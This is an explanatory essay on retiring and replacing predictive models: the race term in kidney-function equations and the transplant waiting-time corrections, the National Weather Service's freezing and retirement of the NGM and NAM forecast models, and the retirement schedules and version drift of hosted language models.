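*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues against the change. It points out that an estimate of 75 from the 2009 equation corresponded to nearly the same measured rate in Black and other patients, whereas a 75 from the 2021 equation corresponds to quite different rates in the two groups, so the old equation was better calibrated within each group. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, likewise reports that the new equation slightly overestimates kidney function in people who are not Black and underestimates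 it in Black people.

This is a drawback, though it is small compared with the error in any individual estimate. According to the College of American Pathologists, about 85% of estimates fall within 30% of the measured rate, whichever equation a laboratory uses. A patient with a true rate of 20 could easily get an estimate anywhere between 14 and 26. But those errors go in both directions, while a multiplier shifts the estimates for a whole group in the same direction.

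Whether it is worse to estimate kidney function too high or too low depends on the decision. An estimate that is too low gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner but may lead to too small a dose of a drug, so no single equation can be cautious for both purposes. The better argument for dropping race is that it was a crude substitute for whatever actually raised creatinine, and each equation raised the estimate by the same percentage for everyone a clinic had recorded as Black.

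A second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, can avoid the dispute because cystatin C levels differ less by race. An equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C is more accurate than one that uses either alone. The task force recommended much wider use of the cystatin C test. In 2019, only 2% of American laboratories ran the test themselves, and most of the others sent samples to outside laboratories.

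### Other countries

The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine did not adopt the American replacement. It first kept the 2009 equation without the values for Black patients, and more recently has backed a European equation, EKFC. Villalvazo, Molinero-Casares and Ortiz (2025), in *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation*, applied both equations to the blood tests of 216,637 adults in Madrid. The share with an estimate low enough to suggest kidney disease was 9.6% with the 2009 equation and 13.4% with EKFC.

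The American equation shifts most Europeans the other way. In *When equations disagree*, published in November 2025, up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria for kidney disease when the 2021 equation replaced the 2009 one. *Potential impact of NICE guidelines on referrals from primary care to nephrology*, which used British patient records, estimated that replacing the MDRD equation with the 2021 one would cut the number of people diagnosed with moderate or severe disease by about a sixth, and that older women would be most likely to lose the diagnosis.

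The effect is smaller in younger groups. An August 2026 study of 21,617 Amsterdam residents aged 18 to 70, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, found that the 2021 equation barely changed who counted as having kidney disease. Even so, a patient could gain or lose a diagnosis by moving from Madrid to Chicago.

### Old equations in laboratory computers

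American laboratories were slow to drop old equations long before the race multiplier was withdrawn. Miller and colleagues cite a 2019 College of American Pathologists survey of about 6,200 laboratories, in which 34% used the 2009 equation and 43% used the 2006 version of the MDRD equation. The remaining 23% used formulas unsuitable for standardised creatinine tests, either the original MDRD equation, which had been corrected 13 years earlier, or the still older Cockcroft–Gault formula. Like the faulty QRISK2 calculator in GPs' software, these outdated formulas produced plausible numbers.

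The 2021 equation spread faster:

| Date | What researchers counted | Share using the 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Laboratories, nationally | 30% |
| October 2022 | Laboratory reports in a large database of patient records | 70% |
| 2023 | Laboratories, nationally | 66% |
| From January 2025 | 38 laboratories in Michigan | 87% |

The October 2022 figure is much higher than the March figure partly because it counts reports rather than laboratories. Quest and Labcorp, which handle over 40% of American test volume, had both switched by July 2022. Patients of small laboratories were the most likely to keep getting results from an old equation.

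The 2023 figure appears in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. The National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *A Vision for Laboratory Testing for Chronic Kidney Disease in Michigan* (2026) still cited that survey for the national picture. Its own survey found that five of 38 laboratories had not switched to the new equation. Only 42 of the 103 hospitals it approached replied, and those that did not reply may well be less likely to have switched. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) described adoption by health systems as uneven in October 2026.

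Replacing the equation involves more than changing one line of arithmetic. Miller and colleagues tell laboratories to test the new program closely around the creatinine levels where the equation changes shape, and to keep old and new results off the same trend line. Otherwise a doctor may see a Black patient's result fall from 62 to 56 and conclude that kidney function is declining, when only the equation has changed. Pharmacists, dietitians and transplant staff need to hear about the change in advance. The National Kidney Foundation's laboratory group wrote a sample request that a laboratory could send to its IT department.

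Pharmacists also still use an older formula to set drug doses. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation called on them to switch to the race-free estimate and acknowledged that this would take time.

### Backdating the waiting list

From 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned equations with a race term. By OPTN's count, 6,629 Black patients joined the kidney waiting list in the next six months, compared with 6,605 in the six months before. The ban also did nothing for people already on the list whose waiting time had started late because of the old equation.

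OPTN's board voted unanimously in December 2022 to correct those dates, according to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, an announcement from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the system for OPTN. From 5 January 2023, every kidney transplant programme had a year to search its patients' records and apply for waiting-time credit on their behalf.

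The rule covers patients who are registered as Black or African American and have a documented result above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term. The hospital sends in either the two values that many laboratories printed side by side, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, or the old result with a recalculation. A doctor signs the application. If the patient in the earlier example got the 20.9 result in March 2019 but started accumulating time only in November 2020, the start date moves back to March 2019 and the patient gains 20 months.

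Howell (2024), in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, counted 13,528 patients with at least one correction in the first year. The median gain in waiting time was 1.7 years and the largest was 21. In the same period, 2,709 of these patients received a kidney from a deceased donor and 158 from a living one.

By June 2025, 21,119 patients had been credited with a total of 51,061 years of waiting time (HealthDay). Of these patients, 7,484 had received a transplant, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Many of them would have got a kidney eventually without the credit, so that number overstates its effect. A team led by Rohan Khazanchi, a doctor and health researcher in Boston, produced a better measure by comparing transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the rule. The rate for Black candidates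 rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off.

The rate for other patients did not fall significantly. An editorial published with the study cited this as evidence against the fear that credit for some patients would make others lose their turn. But with a fixed supply of kidneys, moving some patients up the queue makes others wait longer. Khazanchi cautioned that the result may reflect the larger number of kidneys available in those years (Oza (2026), *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*).

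### Why the dates could be recalculated

Hospitals could recalculate past results without race because the equations were public. Anyone with a patient's creatinine level, age and sex could do the same. An outsider could not do this with the IRS's audit formula, which is secret.

Hospitals also had at least some of the inputs, because laboratories store dated results. If only the final estimate survives, the hospital has to know which equation produced it. Without the multiplier, a recorded 24 from the 2009 equation becomes 20.7, which is too high to qualify, while a 24 from the MDRD equation becomes 19.8, which does qualify. If a laboratory kept only the estimate and not the name of the equation, it may be impossible to decide a patient's claim.

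OPTN had a single national register with each candidate's race and the date their waiting time began, so it could identify whom the old equation might have affected and change their dates in one place. It could also restore any waiting time they had lost. Nobody can undo a heart attack that a patient had after a calculator wrongly ruled out a statin, or a needless tax audit.

The register had to keep using candidates' race to undo the effect of the race-based formula. OPTN would not assess a Black candidate whom a clinic had registered as white. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), a briefing for OPTN's board, therefore proposed that each programme write down how it confirms a candidate's race.

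### Who was missed

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit. Some had lost no time, but others probably had and nobody could prove it. With the 2009 equation, a qualifying result has to come from the period when the unadjusted estimate was between 17.2 and 20. A patient who loses two points a year spends about 1.4 years in that range. If the patient had no blood test during that period, or the hospital can't find the result, there is no evidence of the lost time.

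Obayemi and colleagues looked at what happened at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. UNOS had identified 274 Black candidates there for review:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory results on file | 104 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 109 gained a median of 1.7 years and an average of 2.7, which was higher because a few gained far more than the rest. No one can tell how many of the 104 would have qualified with complete records. Their old blood tests may have been in an emergency department, a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory, none of which shared files with the transplant centre. Patients without credit were more likely to have only results from after they had started dialysis, too late to show when their estimate first reached 20.

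Two other single-centre studies that Obayemi and colleagues cite found that 26% and 54.3% of candidates received credit. Nationally, Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit, and that the share varied between centres (Glasgow 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*). Schold's data don't show whether centres with higher shares searched harder or had patients with better records. The correction favoured people who had seen doctors regularly, and Khazanchi worried that it might widen the gap between them and people who learn of their disease only when their kidneys fail.

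In the first year, all 230 active programmes signed a statement that they had submitted every eligible case, but this was a weak check because the statement didn't say where they had looked. OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) tightened the rule from 10 September 2025. Each programme must now list the sources it searches, record the result in the patient's file, and tell every candidate whether they qualify. The rule also covers new candidates, because the old equation may have overestimated the kidney function of someone who was tested in 2019 and joins the list in 2026.

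In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran's discrimination suit against UNOS to proceed (Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*). That month another federal judge was considering whether a suit against UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai hospital could proceed on behalf of thousands of patients (Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026).

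## Weather models, freezing, replacing and switching off

When laboratories standardised their creatinine tests, researchers had to reissue the MDRD kidney equation, because they had fitted its weights to results from the old tests. The US National Weather Service constantly faces the same problem. Its local forecasts come from regression equations whose inputs come from another model, which its scientists keep trying to improve.

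### Equations fitted to a model's errors

A physical weather model is a program that simulates the atmosphere. It divides the air into a grid of boxes and starts from an estimate, called the analysis, of the temperature, pressure, wind and moisture in each box. Balloons, aircraft, satellites and ground stations supply the measurements for the analysis. The program then uses the laws of physics to calculate conditions a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation to forecast a day or two ahead.

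The weather service introduced the Nested Grid Model (NGM) in March 1985. It divided the air over North America into 16 layers of boxes, each about 80 km wide. A box that size can contain a harbour, a city and a range of hills, but the model gave each box only one temperature.

Model Output Statistics (MOS) turns this output into forecasts for particular places. For each weather station, statisticians collect the model's past forecasts and the weather that followed, and fit regressions that predict the weather from the forecasts. The equations can correct for a hill that the grid is too coarse to show, and can estimate quantities such as the probability of rain.

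Suppose a model is always 3°C too warm at one airport. The regression in model output statistics (MOS) learns to subtract 3°C, so when the model predicts 8°C, MOS correctly forecasts 5°C. Then the modellers fix the error. The model now predicts 5°C, but MOS still subtracts 3°C and forecasts 2°C, so improving the model has made the public forecast worse.

Statisticians can refit the equations, but they need a long run of forecasts from the improved model, and by the time they have one, the modellers will want to change the model again. Rerunning the improved model on several past years of weather would produce the data sooner, as back-scoring did for mortgages, but it takes a lot of computer time. The solution that needs the fewest resources is to stop improving the model.

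### The freeze of 1991 and the fire of 1999

The weather service froze the NGM in August 1991. Rogers, DiMego and Parrish explain in *Changes to the NCEP Regional Analysis and Forecast System (RAFS)* that this protected the work of the laboratory developing MOS equations for it. Known faults therefore stayed in the model. In the winter of 1999–2000, its 12-hour forecasts of surface temperature were still 3.1°C too high on average. MOS could remove most of that error as long as the error stayed the same size.

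On 27 September 1999, a fire at the government's computing centre in Suitland, Maryland, destroyed the supercomputer that ran the NGM. Staff moved the model to a backup machine that was three to four times slower. To save time, they stopped running the NGM's own continuous estimate of the atmosphere and started the model from a global model forecast instead. Its forecasts still came out about an hour later than before. The service had kept the NGM's code frozen for eight years, but this change altered the model's starting conditions.

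A new IBM computer was nearly ready, but nobody had converted the NGM to run on it, and there was no money to keep the backup machine running after March 2000. The service still needed the NGM for a while, because it expected to have MOS equations for the global model by April and planned to offer both sets of forecasts for a year so that users could compare them. Converting all of the NGM's programs would have taken about two person-years, at the expense of work on the Eta, a newer regional model. The modellers judged this not cost-effective.

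Instead they converted only some of the programs. The reduced version had no analysis of its own, so it started from the Eta's analysis over North America and from a global forecast over the rest of the hemisphere. It ran more slowly on the new machine than on the one that burned, but it could start 45 to 60 minutes earlier, so it finished at roughly the same time.

### Testing the reduced version

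Parallel running means running an old version and a new one for the same days and comparing both with the weather that followed. The modellers did this from 16 December 1999 to 14 February 2000, and also reran the new version for July 1999. The July test may be the better comparison with the frozen model, because July 1999 was before the fire, whereas the "existing" version in the winter test was the one on the backup machine.

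The table gives the root-mean-square error of the surface temperature forecasts in °C. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

| Hours ahead | Winter, existing | Winter, reduced | Summer, existing | Summer, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 5.34 | 5.26 |
| 24 | 5.29 | 5.14 | 5.80 | 6.05 |
| 48 | 5.51 | 5.58 | 5.83 | 6.10 |

The differences are small and go both ways. MOS equations work best when the model's average error stays the same, so even an improvement can make the corrected forecasts worse. In winter, the reduced version's 12-hour forecasts were 2.79°C too warm on average, compared with 3.09°C for the existing version. An equation that subtracts 3.09°C would therefore make the new forecasts 0.30°C too cold. In summer, the average error of the 24-hour forecasts rose from 4.35°C too warm to 4.70°C, so an equation that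 subtracts the old error would leave them 0.35°C too warm. No average shifted by more than 0.36°C, which suggested that the old equations would still work.

The MOS laboratory checked this directly at more than 700 places. Errors were about the same for forecasts 12 to 36 hours ahead, but winter temperature forecasts 60 hours ahead became 4% worse.

Rain and snow forecasts lost more skill. Their winter scores fell by 5 to 10%, almost entirely in the western United States. On 4 February 2000 snow fell over the Sierra Nevada. The existing version had predicted precipitation there, but the reduced version and the Eta had not. The reduced NGM inherited a weakness in the Eta's analysis over the eastern Pacific, where western storms come from. It also lost some detail because the Eta had thinner layers than the NGM. Copying the Eta's winds onto the thicker layers sometimes lowered the jet stream's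 peak speeds by 10 to 15%.

Forecasters in local offices also compared the two. Dick Wagenmaker in Detroit looked at eight or nine runs and found the differences insignificant. Joseph Ronco in Maine found that the MOS temperatures usually differed by a degree or two, but once by five degrees at Concord, New Hampshire. The probabilities of rain or snow could differ by 15 percentage points, enough to change a public forecast from "chance" to "likely". In one case the existing version predicted 0.122 inches of precipitation and the reduced one predicted 0.024, which Ronco compared to the difference between an inch of snow and a trace.

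A committee approved the reduced version on 1 March 2000 and scheduled it to start two weeks later. The decision was reasonable because the modellers had measured the loss, knew where it came from, and thought they would need the model for only about another year.

### Nine more years

The NGM ran until 2009. By then the service had models that were better in almost every respect, but products still depended on the NGM. One of them was LAMP, which used the latest observations to update the MOS forecasts derived from the NGM.

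The National Weather Service's *Plan for Removal of NGM-LAMP* (2007) describes how the service replaced the old version of LAMP, which ran separately in each local forecast office and could fail because observations arrived late or somebody deleted a file by accident. The service rebuilt LAMP on the MOS forecasts from the global model, ran it centrally, and increased the number of stations from under 1,000 to about 1,500 before removing the old version. The new LAMP left out rainfall amounts, because not all stations reported rainfall reliably enough to check the forecasts, and forecasts of three separate cloud layers, because their accuracy was doubtful.

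Once LAMP was no longer an obstacle, the service proposed in July 2008 to end the NGM in March 2009. National Weather Service's *Proposed Termination of the NGM and Related NGM-Based Products* (2008) gave users ten weeks to comment. It noted that the NGM ran twice a day and forecast 48 hours ahead, while the global model forecast 384 hours ahead and newer models ran at least four times a day. It also linked to lists of the products that would end, with an alternative for each. The agency's policies at the time required adequate notice before it ended a significant service, according to National Weather Service's *Notification of Proposed Changes to NWS Information Services* (2008).

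The National Weather Service confirmed the decision on 6 November and sent a reminder on 30 January. *Termination of the NGM and NGM-Based Products* (2009) set the NGM's termination for the 12:00 UTC run on 3 March 2009. The NGM's MOS forecasts and a model of how air moves ended with it. The NGM had been frozen for 17 and a half of its 24 years.

Nobody had updated its MOS equations since 1995. Freezing had kept the local forecasts consistent but had also kept them from benefiting from nearly two decades of better physics and finer grids. Freezing would have worked better with an end date set from the start.

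### A retirement plan for the NAM

The North American Mesoscale model (NAM) became the service's main regional model around 2005. Its MOS forecasts, like the NGM's, depended directly on the model. Its retirement was part of a larger effort by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, to replace a collection of overlapping models with a few.

NOAA's *Legacy Model Retirement* gives the order in which models should be retired and names each one's successor. The agency planned to retire an old model once its successor had matched or beaten it on agreed measures of forecast skill. It also committed to identifying every upstream and downstream dependency and planning a transition for each product. It said that retirement is complicated and "often resisted by users".

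The NAM's successor is the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), which divides North America into boxes 3 km wide and starts a new forecast every hour. At its launch, NOAA (2026) announced that the system forecasts seven days ahead for the contiguous United States. The National Weather Service's technical notice, *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS)* (2026), lists 84 hours, or three and a half days, for four runs a day and 18 hours for the rest.

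The National Weather Service began asking for comments more than a year before the switch. Its *Soliciting Comments on Proposed Discontinuation of the North American Mesoscale (NAM) model* (2025) gave users a month to comment, from 26 June 2025, and linked to lists of NAM products that the RRFS would not generate. A second request, *Soliciting comments on the proposed termination of the North American Mesoscale Forecast* (2025), covered the NAM's MOS forecasts, which the agency said would have to end with the model.

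It also identified a downstream dependency. LAMP, by then the Localized Aviation MOS Program, used the NAM's MOS forecasts to predict thunderstorms, lightning and rain. The service planned to feed it the global model's MOS forecasts until staff could recalibrate it. For a time, LAMP's equations would run on inputs they had not been fitted to, which is the mismatch the 1991 freeze was meant to prevent. This time the service accepted the mismatch and told users about it.

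In May 2026 the National Weather Service issued its formal notice, *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026). SREF and HREF are ensembles, which combine several slightly different forecasts to estimate the odds of an event, and HiresW is a set of high-resolution regional runs. All of the listed systems would stop on the day the RRFS started. If that day brought dangerous weather, the switch would wait until the next quiet weekday. The notice listed the web addresses and data headers that would stop working, so programmers can search for them in old code.

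The retirement notice said that a processing system called SmartInit would replace some of the old high-resolution products with versions made from the RRFS's output. Five weeks later, the National Weather Service's *Termination of All Products from SmartInit* (2026) announced that all SmartInit products would end on 21 July. The July revision of the retirement notice still named SmartInit as the source of these replacements.

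### Five dates

The planned dates kept changing for both the switch and the start of the parallel feed, which let outsiders receive the RRFS's forecasts while the NAM was still running.

| Announced | Planned switch | Parallel feed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Possibly March 2026 | |
| 12 May 2026 | 31 August | 9 June |
| By late June | 31 August | 7 July |
| 6 July | 6 October | 11 August |
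| After mid-August | 14 October | Began 12 August |
| Later in the autumn | 3 November | |

The July change came from the National Weather Service's revised notice. Amazon Web Services still listed 14 October on its page for the NAM's data, *NOAA North American Mesoscale Forecast System (NAM)*. The final date and the start of the feed appear in *Upcoming US Model Changes*, a forum thread on the weather site Windy where a moderator, TheRadarGuy, had been following the notices for other users.

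Delaying the switch along with the feed preserved users' time to test their software. If the service had kept the switch on 31 August when the feed slipped to August, they would have had 20 days. At a webinar on 25 June, someone asked whether the switch would move if the feed did, and the service agreed that it should. Users ended up with 83 days, the same as in the May schedule.

The service had planned to distribute the RRFS's forecasts only for the United States, because the full North American grid was too large to send out. The webinar changed this plan too. An ocean forecaster needed data farther offshore, so the service added a coarser version of the whole area, with grid boxes 13 km wide.

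### The objections to losing the NAM

Several participants asked for more time with both models so they could compare them over at least one storm and snow season. One wrote that forecasters knew the NAM's major flaws and had learned over decades to allow for them. These mental corrections, like MOS, were fitted to the NAM's errors and would be useless on 3 November.

In its *Webinar Notes* (2026), the National Weather Service said it lacked the computing power and bandwidth to run and distribute both the RRFS and the models it would replace, and that it had already allocated the capacity their retirement would free up. Development versions of the RRFS had been available for over a year, and the only formal overlap would be the final test of at least 30 days. Users eventually got an overlap of 83 days, from August to early November, which included no winter.

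A winter of testing would have helped show how well the RRFS handles cold-air damming, in which cold air gets trapped against the eastern side of the Appalachians and rain falling into it can freeze. The NAM is known for handling this well. The service admitted that it had not comprehensively assessed the RRFS on cold-air damming and that, based on forecasters' impressions, the new model was probably worse than the NAM. It made cold-air damming a priority for later versions. The RRFS predicts precipitation better than the NAM on average, but an average can hide worse forecasts for one kind of storm, just as a national average hid the reduced NGM's failures in the west.

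The service did better with a question about derechos, which are long-lived lines of thunderstorms with destructive winds. It had no statistics, so it asked colleagues at the Storm Prediction Center to look at three from that June. They found the new system about as good as the models already in use. The sample was small, but the check took little effort, and staff could have done the same for past cases of cold-air damming.

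Other users were glad to see the old models go. Wasatch Weather Weenies' *RRFS to Become Operational August 31, 2026* (2026), a post on a weather blog, expressed no regret about losing any of them. The service said that models built on different core programs each need their own staff. Every old model kept for a few loyal users would therefore take time away from fixing the new one, as the two person-years for the NGM would have done.

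The agency's remark about resistance is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish between people who dislike change and people who have found a real loss, such as the forecaster who was right to worry about cold-air damming.

### What stopped on 3 November

The switch took place on 3 November 2026. *Rapid Refresh Forecast System and RRFS Ensemble Forecast System Output Availability*, an announcement from NSF Unidata, a data service for universities, confirmed that the old systems were gone.

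Pilots lost the winds aloft tables for the contiguous United States, Alaska and Hawaii when the NAM weather model was retired, because the tables drew their data from it. These short coded texts gave the wind and temperature at set heights over set places, and pilots used them to work out flight times, fuel and cruising altitude. AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026) describes them as a staple of flight briefings for decades.

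The Aviation Weather Center directed pilots to interactive maps that had existed since 2017. Ryan (2026), in *NWS Discontinues Traditional Winds Aloft Forecast Tables*, reports that the maps show winds at intervals of 3,000 feet up to 30,000 feet, and extend up to four days ahead. They are more detailed than the tables were and are updated more often, which is probably an improvement for a pilot with a screen. But somebody has to rewrite any flight-planning program that read the old text, because it can't read a map.

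The text of the May retirement notice mentioned the NAM's MOS forecasts but not the winds aloft tables. A separate notice about downstream effects followed later in the year. Listing products by the system that makes them is a weakness because the people affected know a product by what they use it for. A pilot would have had little reason to read a notice about a model called the NAM.

The NAM's other text bulletin, FOUS, also ended. One self-described "old school" user had relied on it for a rough profile of the atmosphere over a station. The RRFS offers similar data in more detail, but in a binary format that needs special software.

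The RRFS has no MOS, and the service doesn't plan to build one. It recommends the National Blend of Models instead, which combines many models and corrects the result statistically. A blend depends less on any single model, so the service can keep improving each model instead of freezing it. But, as one user objected, the blend hides which model a forecast came from. A forecaster who thinks one model is wrong about a storm can't remove it from the blend.

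Retiring the old models also removed some of the evidence for later comparisons. The service said it would take their source code off its website and supply it only on request. It had also proposed removing the pages that showed how accurate their forecasts had been, and it plans no public archive of the RRFS's output. Canada's bank supervisor tells firms to keep a retired model and its documentation for a while as a benchmark, and the same rule would help here. After the winter, forecasters will need the NAM's forecasts of similar storms to check whether the RRFS did worse on cold-air damming.

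### The models that stayed

The published plan was to retire the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), an hourly 3 km model of the United States, when the first version of the RRFS arrived, and to keep the NAM's main 12 km run until a new version of the global model was ready. Instead, the NAM was retired while the HRRR remained in service.

The service said at the webinar that before it could retire the HRRR, the RRFS would have to perform at least as well overall, especially on thunderstorms and rainfall. It gave no figures comparing the two. It expects to retire the HRRR when it replaces the RRFS's dynamical core, the part of the program that solves the equations of motion, but it has no date for that. Until November, Classic FICO also had a named successor but no end date. The new core will probably change the RRFS's errors, which is a good reason not to fit MOS equations to the current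 version.

The Rapid Refresh (RAP), a coarser hourly model, was also on the retirement list and is also still running (Turner, 2026). The HRRR takes the weather at the edges of its area from the RAP, so the RAP probably has to keep running as long as the HRRR does.

The high-resolution runs for Guam continue because the RRFS's grid doesn't reach that far. It's unclear what will happen to the North American Rapid Refresh Ensemble. The service proposed ending it in 2025, but it isn't in the 2026 retirement notice.

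Newer systems have meanwhile come to depend on the HRRR. NOAA's experimental AI forecasting system, HRRRCast, starts from the HRRR's data. For Alaska and the contiguous United States, two of the 14 forecasts in the RRFS's ensemble come from the HRRR, so retiring the old model will also mean changing the system that replaces it.

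## Hosted language models, withdrawn by their makers

The National Weather Service could keep the NAM weather model running until its successor was ready because the service owned both. A hospital that builds a system on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions, usually doesn't own the model and can't keep it running. Most of these models run on their makers' computers. The hospital's software sends each request through an interface called an API, and the hospital pays for the text that goes in and comes out. When the maker withdraws the model, those requests fail or go to a different model.

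The maker of a hosted language model may withdraw it after one year, even if a hospital, bank or agency planned to use it for ten. The earlier cases had the opposite problem. Hospitals kept EuroSCORE, and lenders kept Classic FICO, for years after better scores existed.

### How long the models last

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's page on deprecations (announced retirements), Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Google's release notes for its Gemini models. Two release dates come from Google Cloud. For OpenAI and Anthropic models, the release date is the one in the model's name, which can be slightly earlier than the public launch.

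| Model | Released | Ends | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | 92 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 months | 183 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
| Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic) | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
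| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months | 103 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days |

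The median lifetime in the table is 16 months. At that rate, a hospital that adopted each new model on its release day and used it until its withdrawal would have to change models seven times in ten years, and more often if it adopted models later.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. These periods can be shorter if safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, although neither model is a preview or a specialised variant. OpenAI does not explain the shorter notice on its page.

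Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. For each active model, it also gives a date before which it won't retire it, usually a year after release.

Google's notices vary the most. On 18 September 2026 it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users and said they were not deprecated and would continue until further notice. On 2 November it announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to another model from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects companies' announcements.

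Many organisations buy these models through a cloud reseller, which sets its own retirement dates. Microsoft sets the retirement date of a generally available model at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and says it won't extend that date. This makes planning much easier, but Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026 gives newer models only about a year. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is due to be retired in April 2027.

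AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as available until 8 April 2027, more than four months after Anthropic's own shutdown. The price may rise for the last three months. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days, depending on the model. Once that period begins, a customer who doesn't use the model for 15 days may lose access. A bank that runs a model only for a quarterly stress test could therefore lose it well before the official end date.

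### What a pinned version guarantees

Version pinning means continuing to call one fixed version of a model so that its behaviour does not change. The customer pins a version by naming it in each request. For example, claude-opus-4-5-20251101 refers to one snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, a fixed copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

Some model names are aliases, which the maker can point to a newer version. Google moved its alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A program that used the alias ran on three models between the start of the year and the end of May, even if nobody changed its code.

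Pinning a version prevents this only while that version is available. After Anthropic retires a Claude model, its API returns an error for requests to that model. Google now often sends the request to another model instead. Since 8 October 2026, a program that asks for Gemini 3.7 Flash gets Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now also go to 3.8 Flash, at that model's price, and Google warns that the newer model no longer supports some settings and can break existing programs.

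An error stops the hospital's work, but staff notice it. A rerouted request returns an answer that looks normal, as the faulty QRISK2 calculator did, and only someone who reads the release notes or checks the results will know the model has changed. For a system that few people watch, the error is usually safer if the hospital has a fallback, such as a nurse who can read the letters the model used to sort.

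Microsoft lets customers on its standard services upgrade whenever a new default version appears, upgrade only when the old version expires, or never upgrade, in which case the system stops working on the retirement date.

Microsoft's customers also have little time to test a replacement. The company names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before it retires the old model, because an earlier choice might no longer be the best available. Microsoft says customers of its US government cloud can usually try the replacement for about 30 days before the old model is retired.

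On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on its regional Standard service and moved customers to GPT-5.1. That service had not offered GPT-5.1 before the upgrade, so customers who needed the regional service could not have tested their systems with the new model there in advance.

### The same prompt on a newer model

Researchers can measure the effect of a version change by sending the same request to both versions. In 2023, Chen and colleagues did this with two snapshots of OpenAI's models and found that their behaviour differed. Later studies have examined which answers change.

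Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave models the same prompt, asking them to grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human judges. GPT-4o mini matched the human grade exactly for 55.8% of passages, and the later GPT-5 mini for 35.6%. On a second set of passages, agreement fell from 60.3% to 38.7%.

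The same change of model raised agreement on the first set from 39.0% to 45.1% with a different prompt, which had the model rate how well each passage answered a fixed list of questions. Customers therefore can't tell from somebody else's test whether GPT-5 mini will do better with their own prompts. Random variation is unlikely to explain differences this large, because repeated runs of Google's models gave almost identical averages.

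With the first prompt, the correlation between the model's grades and human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. This suggests that GPT-5 mini still ranked the passages much the same way but graded them at a different level. If so, much of the loss resembles EuroSCORE's loss of calibration, and a customer could recover some of it by moving a threshold.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to grade 1,000 referral letters a week from 0 to 3, and a doctor reads every letter graded 3 the same day. Ninety of the letters are urgent. The old model gives a 3 to 80 of them and to 20 letters that aren't urgent. The new model gives a 3 to only 50 letters, 45 of them urgent, and a 2 to another 120, 40 of them urgent. If the hospital keeps its rule, it misses 45 urgent letters instead of 10. If the doctor also reads the letters graded 2, the hospital misses only five, but the doctor has to read 170 letters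 instead of 100.

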